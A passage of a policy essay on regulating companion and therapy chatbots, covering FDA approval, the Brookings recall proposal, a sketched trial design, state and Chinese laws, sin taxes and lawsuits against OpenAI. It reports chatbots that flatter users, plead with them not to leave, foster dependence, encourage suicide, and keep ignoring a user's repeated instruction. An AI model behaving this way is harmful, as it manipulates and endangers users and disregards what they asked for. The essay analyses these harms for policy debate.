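The FDA's advisers wanted the label on a therapy chatbot to state its intended use, how its maker had shown that it works, what happens to the user's data, where to turn in a crisis and the danger of overuse. An overuse warning requires some idea of how much use is too much. A packet of painkillers can state a maximum daily dose, but nobody knows how many minutes with a companion chatbot are too many. The largest randomised trial doesn't provide a limit, because its participants chatted for about five minutes a day.

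Minutes may also be the wrong way to measure use, since an hour spent on a tax return differs from an hour with a chatbot that pleads with its user to stay. Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

#### Monitoring and recall

Monitoring should be easier for a chatbot than for a pill, because the company already has a record of what its product did. The discussion paper suggests that makers regularly repeat their benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for falling performance. The clinicians' review would let strangers read people's most private conversations. As an alternative, two speakers from MIT proposed at the 2025 meeting that the FDA require an interface through which independent researchers could test a model with simulated users in crisis.

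Withdrawing a faulty chatbot is also quick. Carmakers carry out some recalls by sending a software fix to every car, and OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. However, users can grow attached to a chatbot. A patient whose drug goes off the market can often take a similar one, but many people attached to GPT-4o rejected its replacements. Except in an emergency, a regulator would have to give such people notice and perhaps support.

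### The Brookings proposal

In the Brookings Institution policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes applying much of this model to companion chatbots. Her proposal covers specialised apps such as Replika and companion features in general products, including ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI. It excludes assistants for therapy and elderly care.

She describes three layers of harm. Some chatbots lack guardrails and have encouraged suicide or had sexual conversations with children. Many are designed to create attachment through flattery and human-like behaviour. Finally, they may stop children from learning social skills and erode those of adults, because a companion that is always available and approving removes the friction people learn from.

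Bernstein argues that no company can fix this alone, since one that builds a less addictive product will lose users to its rivals. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with it. A public body could order the company to withdraw a dangerous product. She expects the body to use this power rarely, because carmakers and device makers mostly recall products voluntarily when they know a regulator could force them to.

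Her argument about competition fits the reported fall in engagement when OpenAI made its model less sycophantic. Her evidence that companions harm most of their users is weaker. She writes that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, but the research she cites found only that heavier users were lonelier. She also reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. The decline began long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so chatbots can at most have added to it.

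The proposed test also differs from the one for medicines in that all three things a company would have to show concern harm, not benefit. A regulator who applied the proposed test strictly would have to reject a chatbot that slightly reduced the time people spent with friends, even if it greatly comforted people who had no friends. Under the full test for medicines, the regulator could take that comfort into account, but would also have to reject a harmless chatbot that helped nobody.

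Under current law, software is a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose. Bernstein wants regulators to consider a product's effect on health instead. She says this would not require expanding the FDA's authority, but the definition is in a statute, so Congress would probably have to change it. She accepts that no regulator can yet order a recall of companion chatbots, and leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency should have that power.

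#### Are bans really recalls?

Several bills would stop children from using companion chatbots. The best known is the GUARD Act, a federal proposal that would bar under-18s from chatbots that simulate human relationships. Bernstein thinks these bills work as recalls, and that opponents are wrong to call them bans, because they would take unsafe products off the market for children until companies redesign them. The bills would not affect a chatbot that answers questions about a phone plan.

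A recall usually concerns a particular product found to have a fault. If one make of car has bad brakes, its maker fixes them and sells the car again, while other cars stay on the road. The GUARD Act would remove a whole category of products without anyone examining them. As Bernstein describes the bill, a company could return to the market by building something that no longer simulates companionship, but not by showing in a good trial that its companion helps lonely 16-year-olds.

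A New York bill comes closer to her description. It lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals and keeping personal information in memory, so a company could remove those features and offer the rest of the product to children.

The broader bans look more like age limits on alcohol, and Bernstein herself says they function as minimum age requirements. Drug regulators may approve a medicine for adults while they wait for evidence about children, and a ban would work the same way if it let an agency exempt any product that had passed a suitable trial with teenagers. Legislators could add such a clause, which would give companies a reason to pay for the missing research.

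### What the FDA has done

When the FDA's advisers met on 6 November 2025, their chair said they would discuss devices meant for mental-health conditions and would not focus on generally available AI tools. The FDA varied its example, first letting people buy the chatbot without a prescription, then having it diagnose depression by itself, and finally having it treat several conditions. The advisers were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than with one for moderate or severe depression. For the versions that worked without a doctor, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent researchers, and suggested comparing such a chatbot with one that involves a human. The risks they named included an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot that seems human.

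Members of the public disagreed about whether to regulate products outside this definition. Sneha Dave of the patients' group Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices because many young people already use them for mental-health support. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, replied that well-designed wellness products are low risk and that existing rules are enough.

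In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on low-risk wellness products, most of which it does not review. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has loosened some restrictions on which digital tools qualify for this exemption. Many AI developers present their products as "general wellness" tools to avoid review, according to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). A company may avoid review if it offers to help people feel calmer, but not if it offers to treat an anxiety disorder.

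The discussion paper followed on 18 August. Under its proposal, a device's risk rating would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In Mondaq's example, a device that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

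That exchange would suit products that change every few months, but the agency may not make it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar exchanges before but been reluctant to adopt them, and that some of the monitoring may require new legal powers. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen opposed leaving such problems until after products are on sale. He also warned that a company might use the FDA's authorisation to defend itself against people its product had harmed.

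Companies and patients had until 19 October to comment on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices, and hundreds of comments arrived (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Rules may still be far off. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. It has started a pilot scheme that lets companies offer digital treatments without prior authorisation while they collect data on the results. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

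#### Why a general assistant falls outside

None of this applies to most of what people do with ChatGPT or Claude. The FDA's power over software depends on what the maker intends it for, and general assistants are for writing, coding and conversation. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI products count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency to leave out any tool that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

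MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who had used language models had turned to one for mental health. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to sell a similar chatbot for conversation, perhaps to many of the same depressed people. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid claiming any health benefit, and so to avoid the trials that would support such a claim.

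### Objections to approval before sale

#### Delay

A useful product does no good while it waits for approval. Suppose a companion chatbot makes 95% of its users better off by 1 unit a year and the rest worse off by 10. The average gain is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 units per user a year, so a two-year delay loses 0.9 units per user. If testing during the delay led the maker to halve the harm, the average gain would rise to 0.7 a year, and the extra 0.25 a year would make up for the delay after about 3.6 years on the market. If the maker replaced the model after two years, the testing would make up for the delay only if its lessons also improved later models.

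The result would reverse if the chatbot harmed 10% of users. The average would then be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 a year, and keeping the chatbot off the market would do good even if nobody learned anything. The argument therefore depends on data about harm that nobody has yet collected. Until someone does, as Bernstein says, a company is testing its product on all its users.

She also replies that a refusal is rarely final. More than a third of applications to sell a drug get a letter listing what is wrong, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed. But people who could have used the product go without it in the meantime. In a footnote, Bernstein mentions a study of students in which 3% said that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a regulator would have to consider how withdrawing the app might affect people like them.

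#### Free speech

Regulating chatbots like medicines could face a constitutional challenge in the United States, because chatbots produce words and the Constitution limits how the government can regulate speech. Bernstein answers that courts have so far declined to treat the output of companion chatbots as protected speech. She adds that her framework targets how a product works rather than what it expresses, and courts apply a less demanding test to such rules.

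This is convincing for features like notifications, which an agency could limit without reading any messages. It is less convincing for flattery, which she also counts as a design feature. To decide whether a chatbot flattered the woman with the restaurant plan, an official would have to read the reply and judge whether the plan deserved the praise. A rule against flattery could therefore let a government agency decide which opinions are too kind.

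#### Entrenchment of large firms

A trial costs about the same however many customers a company has. If it cost $10 million, a company with 100 million users would spend 10 cents per user, and one with 50,000 users would spend $200. Owners of small firms complained to the FDA in 2025 about slow and expensive reviews of digital-health products. A uniform rule might end the competition to make the most addictive assistant, but its cost might also reduce the number of competitors.

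One idea in the FDA's paper might help small firms. The developer of a large model could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about it, and smaller companies that built on the model could refer to that file in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), they would still have to show independently that their own products were safe and effective. That is probably the expensive part, so public money for independent trials would help them more.

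#### Adults' freedom to choose

Requiring approval before sale would stop an adult from using an unapproved chatbot even if he knew and accepted the risks. Feinberg would object, since he would let a competent adult smoke. Bernstein blames such objections on a misunderstanding of what the bans do, but an adult who wants the product loses access to it whether officials call the measure a ban or a recall. Her reply works better for children, the subject of the bills she defends. For adults, she mainly has in mind the worst products, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, which few people would knowingly choose.

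A better reply is that people can't consent to risks that nobody has measured. The man who chats at one in the morning knows when his alarm will ring, but he can't know whether a year of such nights will leave him with fewer friends, and he can't find out by reading reviews. A soft paternalist could accept a rule that required companies to measure such risks.

This supports requiring the trial more than it supports banning the product. A regulator could make companies publish the results on the label and then let adults decide. It could also reserve the word "companion", or any claim to relieve loneliness, for products that had passed a trial. People who wanted evidence could then choose those products, and others could still use whatever they liked. The case for banning a product for adults is strongest when its effects are severe and hard to undo, or when it impairs the judgement people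 would need to stop using it. Evidence that chatbots impair judgement in this way is still limited for most users.

### A trial that could support approval

Researchers have already tested one chatbot roughly as medicines are tested. A team at Dartmouth found that models trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so experts wrote the training material for a new chatbot, Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that people who used Therabot in a randomised trial had strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. Therabot has a medical purpose, but researchers running a trial of a companion chatbot would first need a claim to test, such as that the product makes lonely adults less lonely over a year.

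The researchers could recruit people who were about to sign up for a companion app, since newcomers who are paid to try one may react differently. They would then randomly assign participants to three groups.

| Group | What people get | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | The chatbot as its maker sells it | How people fare with the product |
| Plain version | The same model, with no claims to have feelings and no attempts to delay a goodbye | Whether those features help or harm |
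| Own choice | The price of a subscription, to spend on anything except a companion chatbot | Whether the product is better than what people would otherwise do |

The third group, which has no chatbot, addresses Tappin's objection that a chatbot's effects depend on what it replaces. Many trials instead put the comparison group on a waiting list, but the FDA's advisers doubted that this was suitable. People who expect to get a companion soon may put off looking for other company, which would make the chatbot seem more helpful than it is. People in the two chatbot groups needn't know which version they have, but those in the third group will know they have none, so the interviewers who assess participants at the end should not be told who was in which group.

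A year-long trial would give any isolation time to appear, and it would match the twelve-month period in the criteria for gaming disorder. Everyone in the chatbot groups could then stop using their chatbot for four weeks, with help available, so that researchers could see whether any distress passed.

The main outcome would be loneliness at the end of the year. The researchers would also record dependence, time spent with other people, and serious events such as self-harm. They could ask participants whether they would start again knowing what they know now, though attachment would make their answers weaker evidence than the other measures.

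The size of the trial depends on the harm it needs to detect. By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a rise in dependence from 2% to 4% would take about 1,160 per group, or roughly 4,700 people in all if a quarter dropped out. Detecting a harm that rose from one person in 1,000 to two would take about 24,000 per group. No company is likely to run a trial that large before launch, so a regulator would have to look for the rarest and perhaps worst harms once the product is on sale.

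A regulator might approve the companion if it reduced loneliness by at least 0.2 standard deviations more than people's own choices did and showed no sign of raising dependence by two points. If the plain version worked as well and fewer people became dependent on it, the regulator could approve only that version.

The trial would not show how companions affect teenagers, which is the question behind the bans. The FDA's advisers wanted products designed for each age group and large trials run by specialists. Abrams argued that children should not use autonomous therapy chatbots until trials had shown them to be safe and effective in adults, and testing in adults first would make sense for companions too.

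By the time the researchers published their results, the company would probably have replaced the model. The comparison between the first two groups should stay useful for longer, because a new model can still have features such as claims to have feelings or pleas to people who are trying to leave. A regulator that learned which of these features did harm could set rules for them and require a full trial only when a company introduced a new one.

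## Regulating assistants like tobacco and alcohol

Governments try to reduce the harm from cigarettes and alcohol with age limits, warnings, limits on amount, bans on particular features, taxes and lawsuits. Lawmakers and state attorneys general now apply all of these except taxes to chatbots. Each measure helps some people who would otherwise choose badly and burdens others who would not.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Whom it covers |
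|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | Users of any age |
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Some duties towards everyone, others only towards known minors |
| China, rules on human-like services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Users of any age, with extra rules for minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed on 10 September 2026, with most duties starting on 1 July 2027 | Minors, but companies must check everyone's age or treat everyone as a child |
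| New York, Article 48 | Signed on 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Minors, but companies must check everyone's age |
| United States, GUARD Act | Proposed | Minors |

The two New York laws cover different products. Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), applies to a system that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for research, efficiency or technical help. Article 48 applies to almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and exempts a research tool only if it cannot talk about anything else. OpenAI might therefore argue that Article 47 does not apply to ChatGPT, but would have a much harder time arguing the same about Article 48.

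### Age limits

A shop won't sell beer to any 15-year-old, even one who would stop after a can. The usual justification is that children do not yet have basic autonomy. But a ban on companion chatbots would also turn away a teenager who talks to one because he has no friends at school. It would also change a common habit. The Indian Express reports that the office of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited research in which 52% of teenagers regularly used an AI companion.

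The European Parliament has proposed a ban like the GUARD Act's. In November 2025 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with younger teenagers allowed to use them if their parents agreed.

New York and California let minors use chatbots but require companies to change what the chatbots offer them. California also lets a company exclude children if it explains on its website how it checks ages. Excluding them may be cheaper than the risk assessments and audits that Adam's Law requires of companies that admit them. The law is meant to make chatbots safer for children, but it may leave them with fewer to use, possibly those from companies that ignore the law.

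#### Checking everyone's age

An age limit also affects adults, because a company has to find out who is an adult. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the bill that became Article 48, lets a company offer the barred features only after checking the user's age. Adults cannot simply declare that they are over 18. The company must offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information immediately after the check.

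California relies on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store that gives each app the user's age bracket, so fewer companies need to see an identity document. A company that does not want to check ages can apply the children's protections to everyone instead. It may then lift the default limits only for users it actually knows are not children.

A shop assistant who checks a driving licence usually forgets the name on it, but a chatbot company that checks ID also has a record of what the person says afterwards. Showing ID is therefore riskier for someone who talks to a chatbot about his father's death than for someone buying beer, because a leak could connect his name to his conversations.

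New York's employers objected to an earlier version of the bill in The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, partly because they thought its age checks contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final law keeps both, protecting people the company knows are minors and also requiring it to check everyone's age. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) suggests that a company with a proper age check might escape liability when a minor gets past it.

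### Warnings

Cigarette warnings describe what smoking may do to smokers, whereas the notices that New York and California require mostly disclose that a chatbot is not human. In New York, the operator of an AI companion must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

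The reminders are partly meant to interrupt people. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblyman Alex Bores said that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts them as they become attached. But the man who chats from one until two would see only the opening notice.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to suggest a break, but only for users they know to be minors. Adults get a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have given the three-hourly notice to everyone. It would also have made companies take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards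 at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The legislature dropped the rule on rewards before passing the bill.

Notices that a chatbot is an AI hardly burden people who enjoy talking to it, though a few may find them hurtful. They probably do little for people who already know. A notice more like a cigarette warning would describe a risk, for example that some users find it hard to stop. California comes closest by requiring companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A more specific warning would need better evidence about how many people become dependent and on which products.

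### Limits on amount

Many places limit when people can buy alcohol, or how much a bar may serve them. Adam's Law sets similar limits on children's use of companion chatbots. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets a default limit of one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The company also has to turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings.

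For a child who would otherwise stay up until three, the limit acts as a commitment device set by someone else. A child with an attentive parent also loses little, since the parent can allow more time before an exam. But the company may not change the limits at all for children without a linked parent account. This group includes children whose parents take no interest, who may most need someone to talk to.

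The daily limit counts every minute the same, whatever the child is doing. Suppose a 15-year-old spends two hours revising chemistry with a chatbot that falls under California's definition because it can also meet her social needs. She then has no time left to talk to it about being bullied. But a child who wants to role-play all evening can get another two hours from a different company's chatbot, much as people who limited some phone apps spent more time on others.

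California's Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the reminder every three hours. The National Law Review reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, Californian children appear to have neither the old reminder nor the new limits.

China has also used time spent as a trigger for intervention, for adults as well as children. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotion. Under the draft, a service had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave a companion easily when they asked to. Companies could not design services to create dependence or replace human contact, and they needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Shortly before the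 final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents. Rules on how companions behave can therefore also lead companies to withdraw them, including from people who used them without regret.

### Bans on design features

Some governments ban flavoured cigarettes but allow plain ones. Banning particular chatbot features could similarly protect people without taking away the whole product. Such a ban takes more from users when more of them want the feature. Few users would choose in advance to have a chatbot plead with them when they say goodbye, so banning such pleas would take away almost nothing they want. Banning memory would take away more, because many people would choose it in advance.

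The two states have signed bans that cover both sorts of feature.

| Feature | New York, Article 48 | California, Adam's Law | A minor who might lose by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | No "flattery or sycophancy" | No excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context | One whose work deserves strong praise |
| Memory | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Off by default, except for safety and some other purposes | One who has to explain an illness again each day |
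| Claims to be human or have feelings | None, even as a fictional character | No claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | One who enjoys acting out stories |
| Questions about feelings | None beyond a direct response to the user | Allowed, but the chatbot may not encourage reliance on it for emotional support | One whom nobody else asks |
| Holding the user's attention | Engagement may not override safety guardrails | The chatbot may not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often | Almost nobody |

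New York's rules are stricter than California's because they forbid a chatbot from ever producing such replies, while California requires reasonable measures to prevent them. In the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Jim Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, said no other state protects children from AI as strongly as New York does.

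#### Vague terms

Article 48 does not define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that some of the article's broad categories make it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. If a 16-year-old shows a chatbot a short story and the chatbot tells her the ending is the best part, this might be flattery or useful criticism. It might also count as a personal opinion, which the law bars even when the user asks for one.

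The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. If a company thought that one in 10,000 of its compliments would lead to that penalty, it would expect each compliment to cost $2.50, probably far more than it earns from a reply. It would do better to make the chatbot cold. The attorney general may in practice pursue only blatant cases, and can write rules that make the terms clearer. Broad terms also have an advantage, because a company could easily evade a list of forbidden phrases. California's wording seems a reasonable compromise, since it allows praise that fits the work.

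#### Protection that removes help

New York's rule on memory may sometimes prevent a chatbot from helping. Suppose a teenager tells it on Tuesday that he has been cutting himself, and on Thursday asks for ways to get through a bad evening. Article 48 bars the chatbot from using what he said on Tuesday about his health and makes no exception for his safety. Article 47 still requires a companion to detect signs of self-harm, but he may not show any on Thursday. Under Adam's Law, the chatbot could remember what it needed to keep him safe.

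The rule against unprompted questions has a similar drawback. It would stop a companion chatbot from prolonging a conversation by repeatedly asking a child how they feel, but it could also stop the chatbot from asking whether a boy is all right when he writes at four in the morning and mentions only homework.

#### Europe

The EU has no law specifically on addictive chatbots. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, but both the distortion and the harm could be hard to prove for a companion chatbot that users say they enjoy.

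The European Commission has gone further with social media. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its 2026 work programme also included plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year. The act is meant to deal with addictive design more generally, but the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text after the proposal, so any new duties are probably years away.

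### Taxes on tempting goods

Governments tax alcohol partly because drinkers harm other people, for example by driving drunk. *Optimal Sin Taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006) studies a tax that protects the drinkers themselves. It addresses what economists call an internality, a cost that people impose on their future selves and neglect when choosing. None of the chatbot laws described above includes such a tax, but the theory shows what this kind of tax could do.

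Suppose that a user who has already chatted for x hours in a month gets pleasure worth 10 − x dollars an hour from going on, and that every hour costs him $4 in tiredness the next day. Without present bias, he stops after 6 hours, when the pleasure has fallen to $4. With a β of 0.6, the tiredness feels like only $2.40, so he goes on for 7.6 hours. The internality is the $1.60 an hour that he neglects. In general it is:

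internality per hour = (1 − β) × later cost per hour

If every user had a β of 0.6, a tax of $1.60 an hour, paid immediately, would bring them all back to 6 hours. But if half of them had no present bias, the tax would make that half chat too little. In this example, someone who is d hours away from his best amount loses d²/2 dollars. A tax of t dollars an hour leaves the biased users 1.6 − t hours above their best amount and the others t hours below theirs, so a tax of $0.80 an hour minimizes the total loss.

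Now suppose that the government returns the money to users in equal shares. The average user pays $4.80 a month and gets $4.80 back.

| User | Hours before the tax | Hours after | Change in what chatting is worth | Refund minus tax | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β of 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 | +$0.96 | −$0.64 | +$0.32 |
| No present bias | 6 | 5.2 | −$0.32 | +$0.64 | +$0.32 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that taxing a tempting good and returning the revenue can benefit both people with good self-control and people without it. Those with good self-control buy less of the good, so they get back more than they pay. Some tax is worthwhile even if few people lack self-control. A very small tax does almost no harm to users with good self-control, because the hours of chatting they give up were worth barely more to them than stopping, while every hour given up by a user who lacks self-control had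 been harming him.

The tax can still hurt people who have good reasons to use a product heavily. Suppose a widow with no present bias has nobody else to talk to, so her pleasure starts at $16 an hour and she chats for 12 hours a month. After the tax, she chats for 11.2 hours and pays $8.96 in tax. If few users are like her and the refund stays at $4.80, she ends up $4.48 worse off, even though she had made no mistake.

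The tax also works less well if people pay it later. If it appears on a bill at the end of the month, someone with a β of 0.6 treats the $0.80 as only $0.48 while he is chatting, so he cuts his use less.

#### What a government could tax

A tax can raise the price of cigarettes, but many chatbots are free. A government could tax subscriptions, but another hour of use would still cost a subscriber nothing extra. The tax would mainly deter light users, for whom the product is barely worth its price.

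A government could charge by the hour instead, as in the example, but the example assumes that every hour does the same harm. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two feeds can hold people for equally long and still differ greatly in value to their users. A tax on time would charge both equally. It would also charge as much for an hour an assistant spends helping with a tax return as for an hour it spends pleading with the user to stay.

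Charging the company instead of the user would give the company a reason to make its product easier to leave, without relying on the user to resist temptation. But the company could also save money by giving curt answers, or by ending the conversation about the man's father.

A narrower tax could apply only to time people spend past a limit they set themselves, since exceeding it is better evidence of an internality. But companies would then profit from hiding the limit setting in a menu. A tax on advertising revenue would avoid that problem and might move companies towards subscriptions, which give them less reason to hold people's attention. However, it would treat a harmless chatbot with advertisements like a harmful one. If officials knew which feature did the harm, they could regulate it directly, so taxes currently look like the least promising of these instruments for chatbots.

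### Liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens, which leaves the product on sale and lets the company decide how to make it safer. American states sued tobacco companies in the 1990s and are now suing OpenAI.

#### The states' allegations

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, particularly to parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

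According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want penalties, damages, the profits from young users who were harmed, and orders changing how ChatGPT operates. No court has found the allegations to be true.

In *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Eric Porterfield responded that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections". He added that no system can be perfect and that OpenAI would keep improving its safeguards, which include parental controls and break reminders. The company says that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity. Even if that is right, the suits concern harm that may come to the other 10%.

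Most of these claims rest on consumer protection law, under which the states can win by showing that OpenAI misled people, without necessarily proving that ChatGPT is addictive. Other states have sued as well. Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November, seeks at least $2 billion and, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), alleges that OpenAI gave ChatGPT features "designed to hook users".

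#### Dependence as a defect

Florida went further in June, when it sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT was deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence, by acting as a friend or even a romantic partner, to raise engagement and subscription revenue.

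Private suits make similar claims on behalf of adults. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man alleges that GPT-4o isolated him from friends and family and told him it would be with him "forever and always." In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic and sold it without any warning.

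In many American states, an injured person can prove a design defect by showing that the company could reasonably have used a safer design. For a companion chatbot, a safer design might be the same model without claims to have feelings or attempts to delay a user's goodbye. The person also has to show that the design caused the injury, and researchers have not yet established that chatbot design causes dependence.

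A further objection is that many people buy a companion chatbot for its warmth. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, wrote in its 1965 summary of injury law that good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk, and it took the same view of good tobacco. But whiskey containing a dangerous amount of a poisonous oil would be unreasonably dangerous. By that reasoning, warmth alone would not be a defect in a companion chatbot, but a hidden tendency to make users feel guilty for leaving might be.

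One lawsuit describes a clearer candidate for regulation. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, Rita Chesterton alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions or suggestions, and that it kept going back to them. If this is true, the product failed to do what she asked, so a court would not have to decide what was good for her.

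Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

#### How liability affects other users

Liability should help people who make mistakes if it leads companies to remove harmful features, and it compensates some of the people companies fail to protect. But it burdens other users when companies remove features that do more good than harm. Suppose a feature gives 995 users pleasure worth $1 each and does $100 of harm to each of five others, for a net benefit of $495. If the company earns only $200 from the feature and has to pay $500 in damages, it will remove the feature, because it pays for all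 of the harm but receives only part of the benefit.

The company could raise its price, or identify the five people and protect them. If it can't identify them, it may choose to make the product blander for everyone. A court order that applied only when an assistant pleads with users not to leave or ignores their instructions would harm other users much less than awarding damages for emotional attachment in general.

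### How far the rules reach adults

None of these laws limits how long a competent adult can talk to a chatbot. In New York, people who use companion apps will see a notice. Companion apps in both states must also refer suicidal users of any age to crisis services. In these respects, the rules for adults are milder than those for smokers. Feinberg would have let the state remind smokers of the dangers and perhaps tax them.

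If the woman with the restaurant plan were 17 and lived in New York, then from January 2027 a chatbot could not legally flatter her. Because she is an adult, a chatbot that has checked her age can call the plan excellent, and Article 48 does not require it to mention the rent. The laws are even less relevant to the office worker's resignation letter, because they cover companionship, self-harm and deception, and his problem is that an assistant will do what he tells it to.

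Some proposals would do more for adults. A pending New York bill, S7263A, would stop companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional to users of any age. Even a follower of Mill could support it, because it would protect users from a false belief without taking away a choice.

The laws also may not survive in their present form. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a presidential order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds.

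The greater effect on adults may come from how companies choose to comply. A company that finds age checks expensive can give every Californian the children's version, which limits sessions to one hour, and adults would then have to prove their age to keep talking. A company facing several state laws and dozens of lawsuits may also make one cautious chatbot for everybody. Either way, the man at one in the morning would face limits that no legislature had decided to put on him, and he would have no law to challenge.
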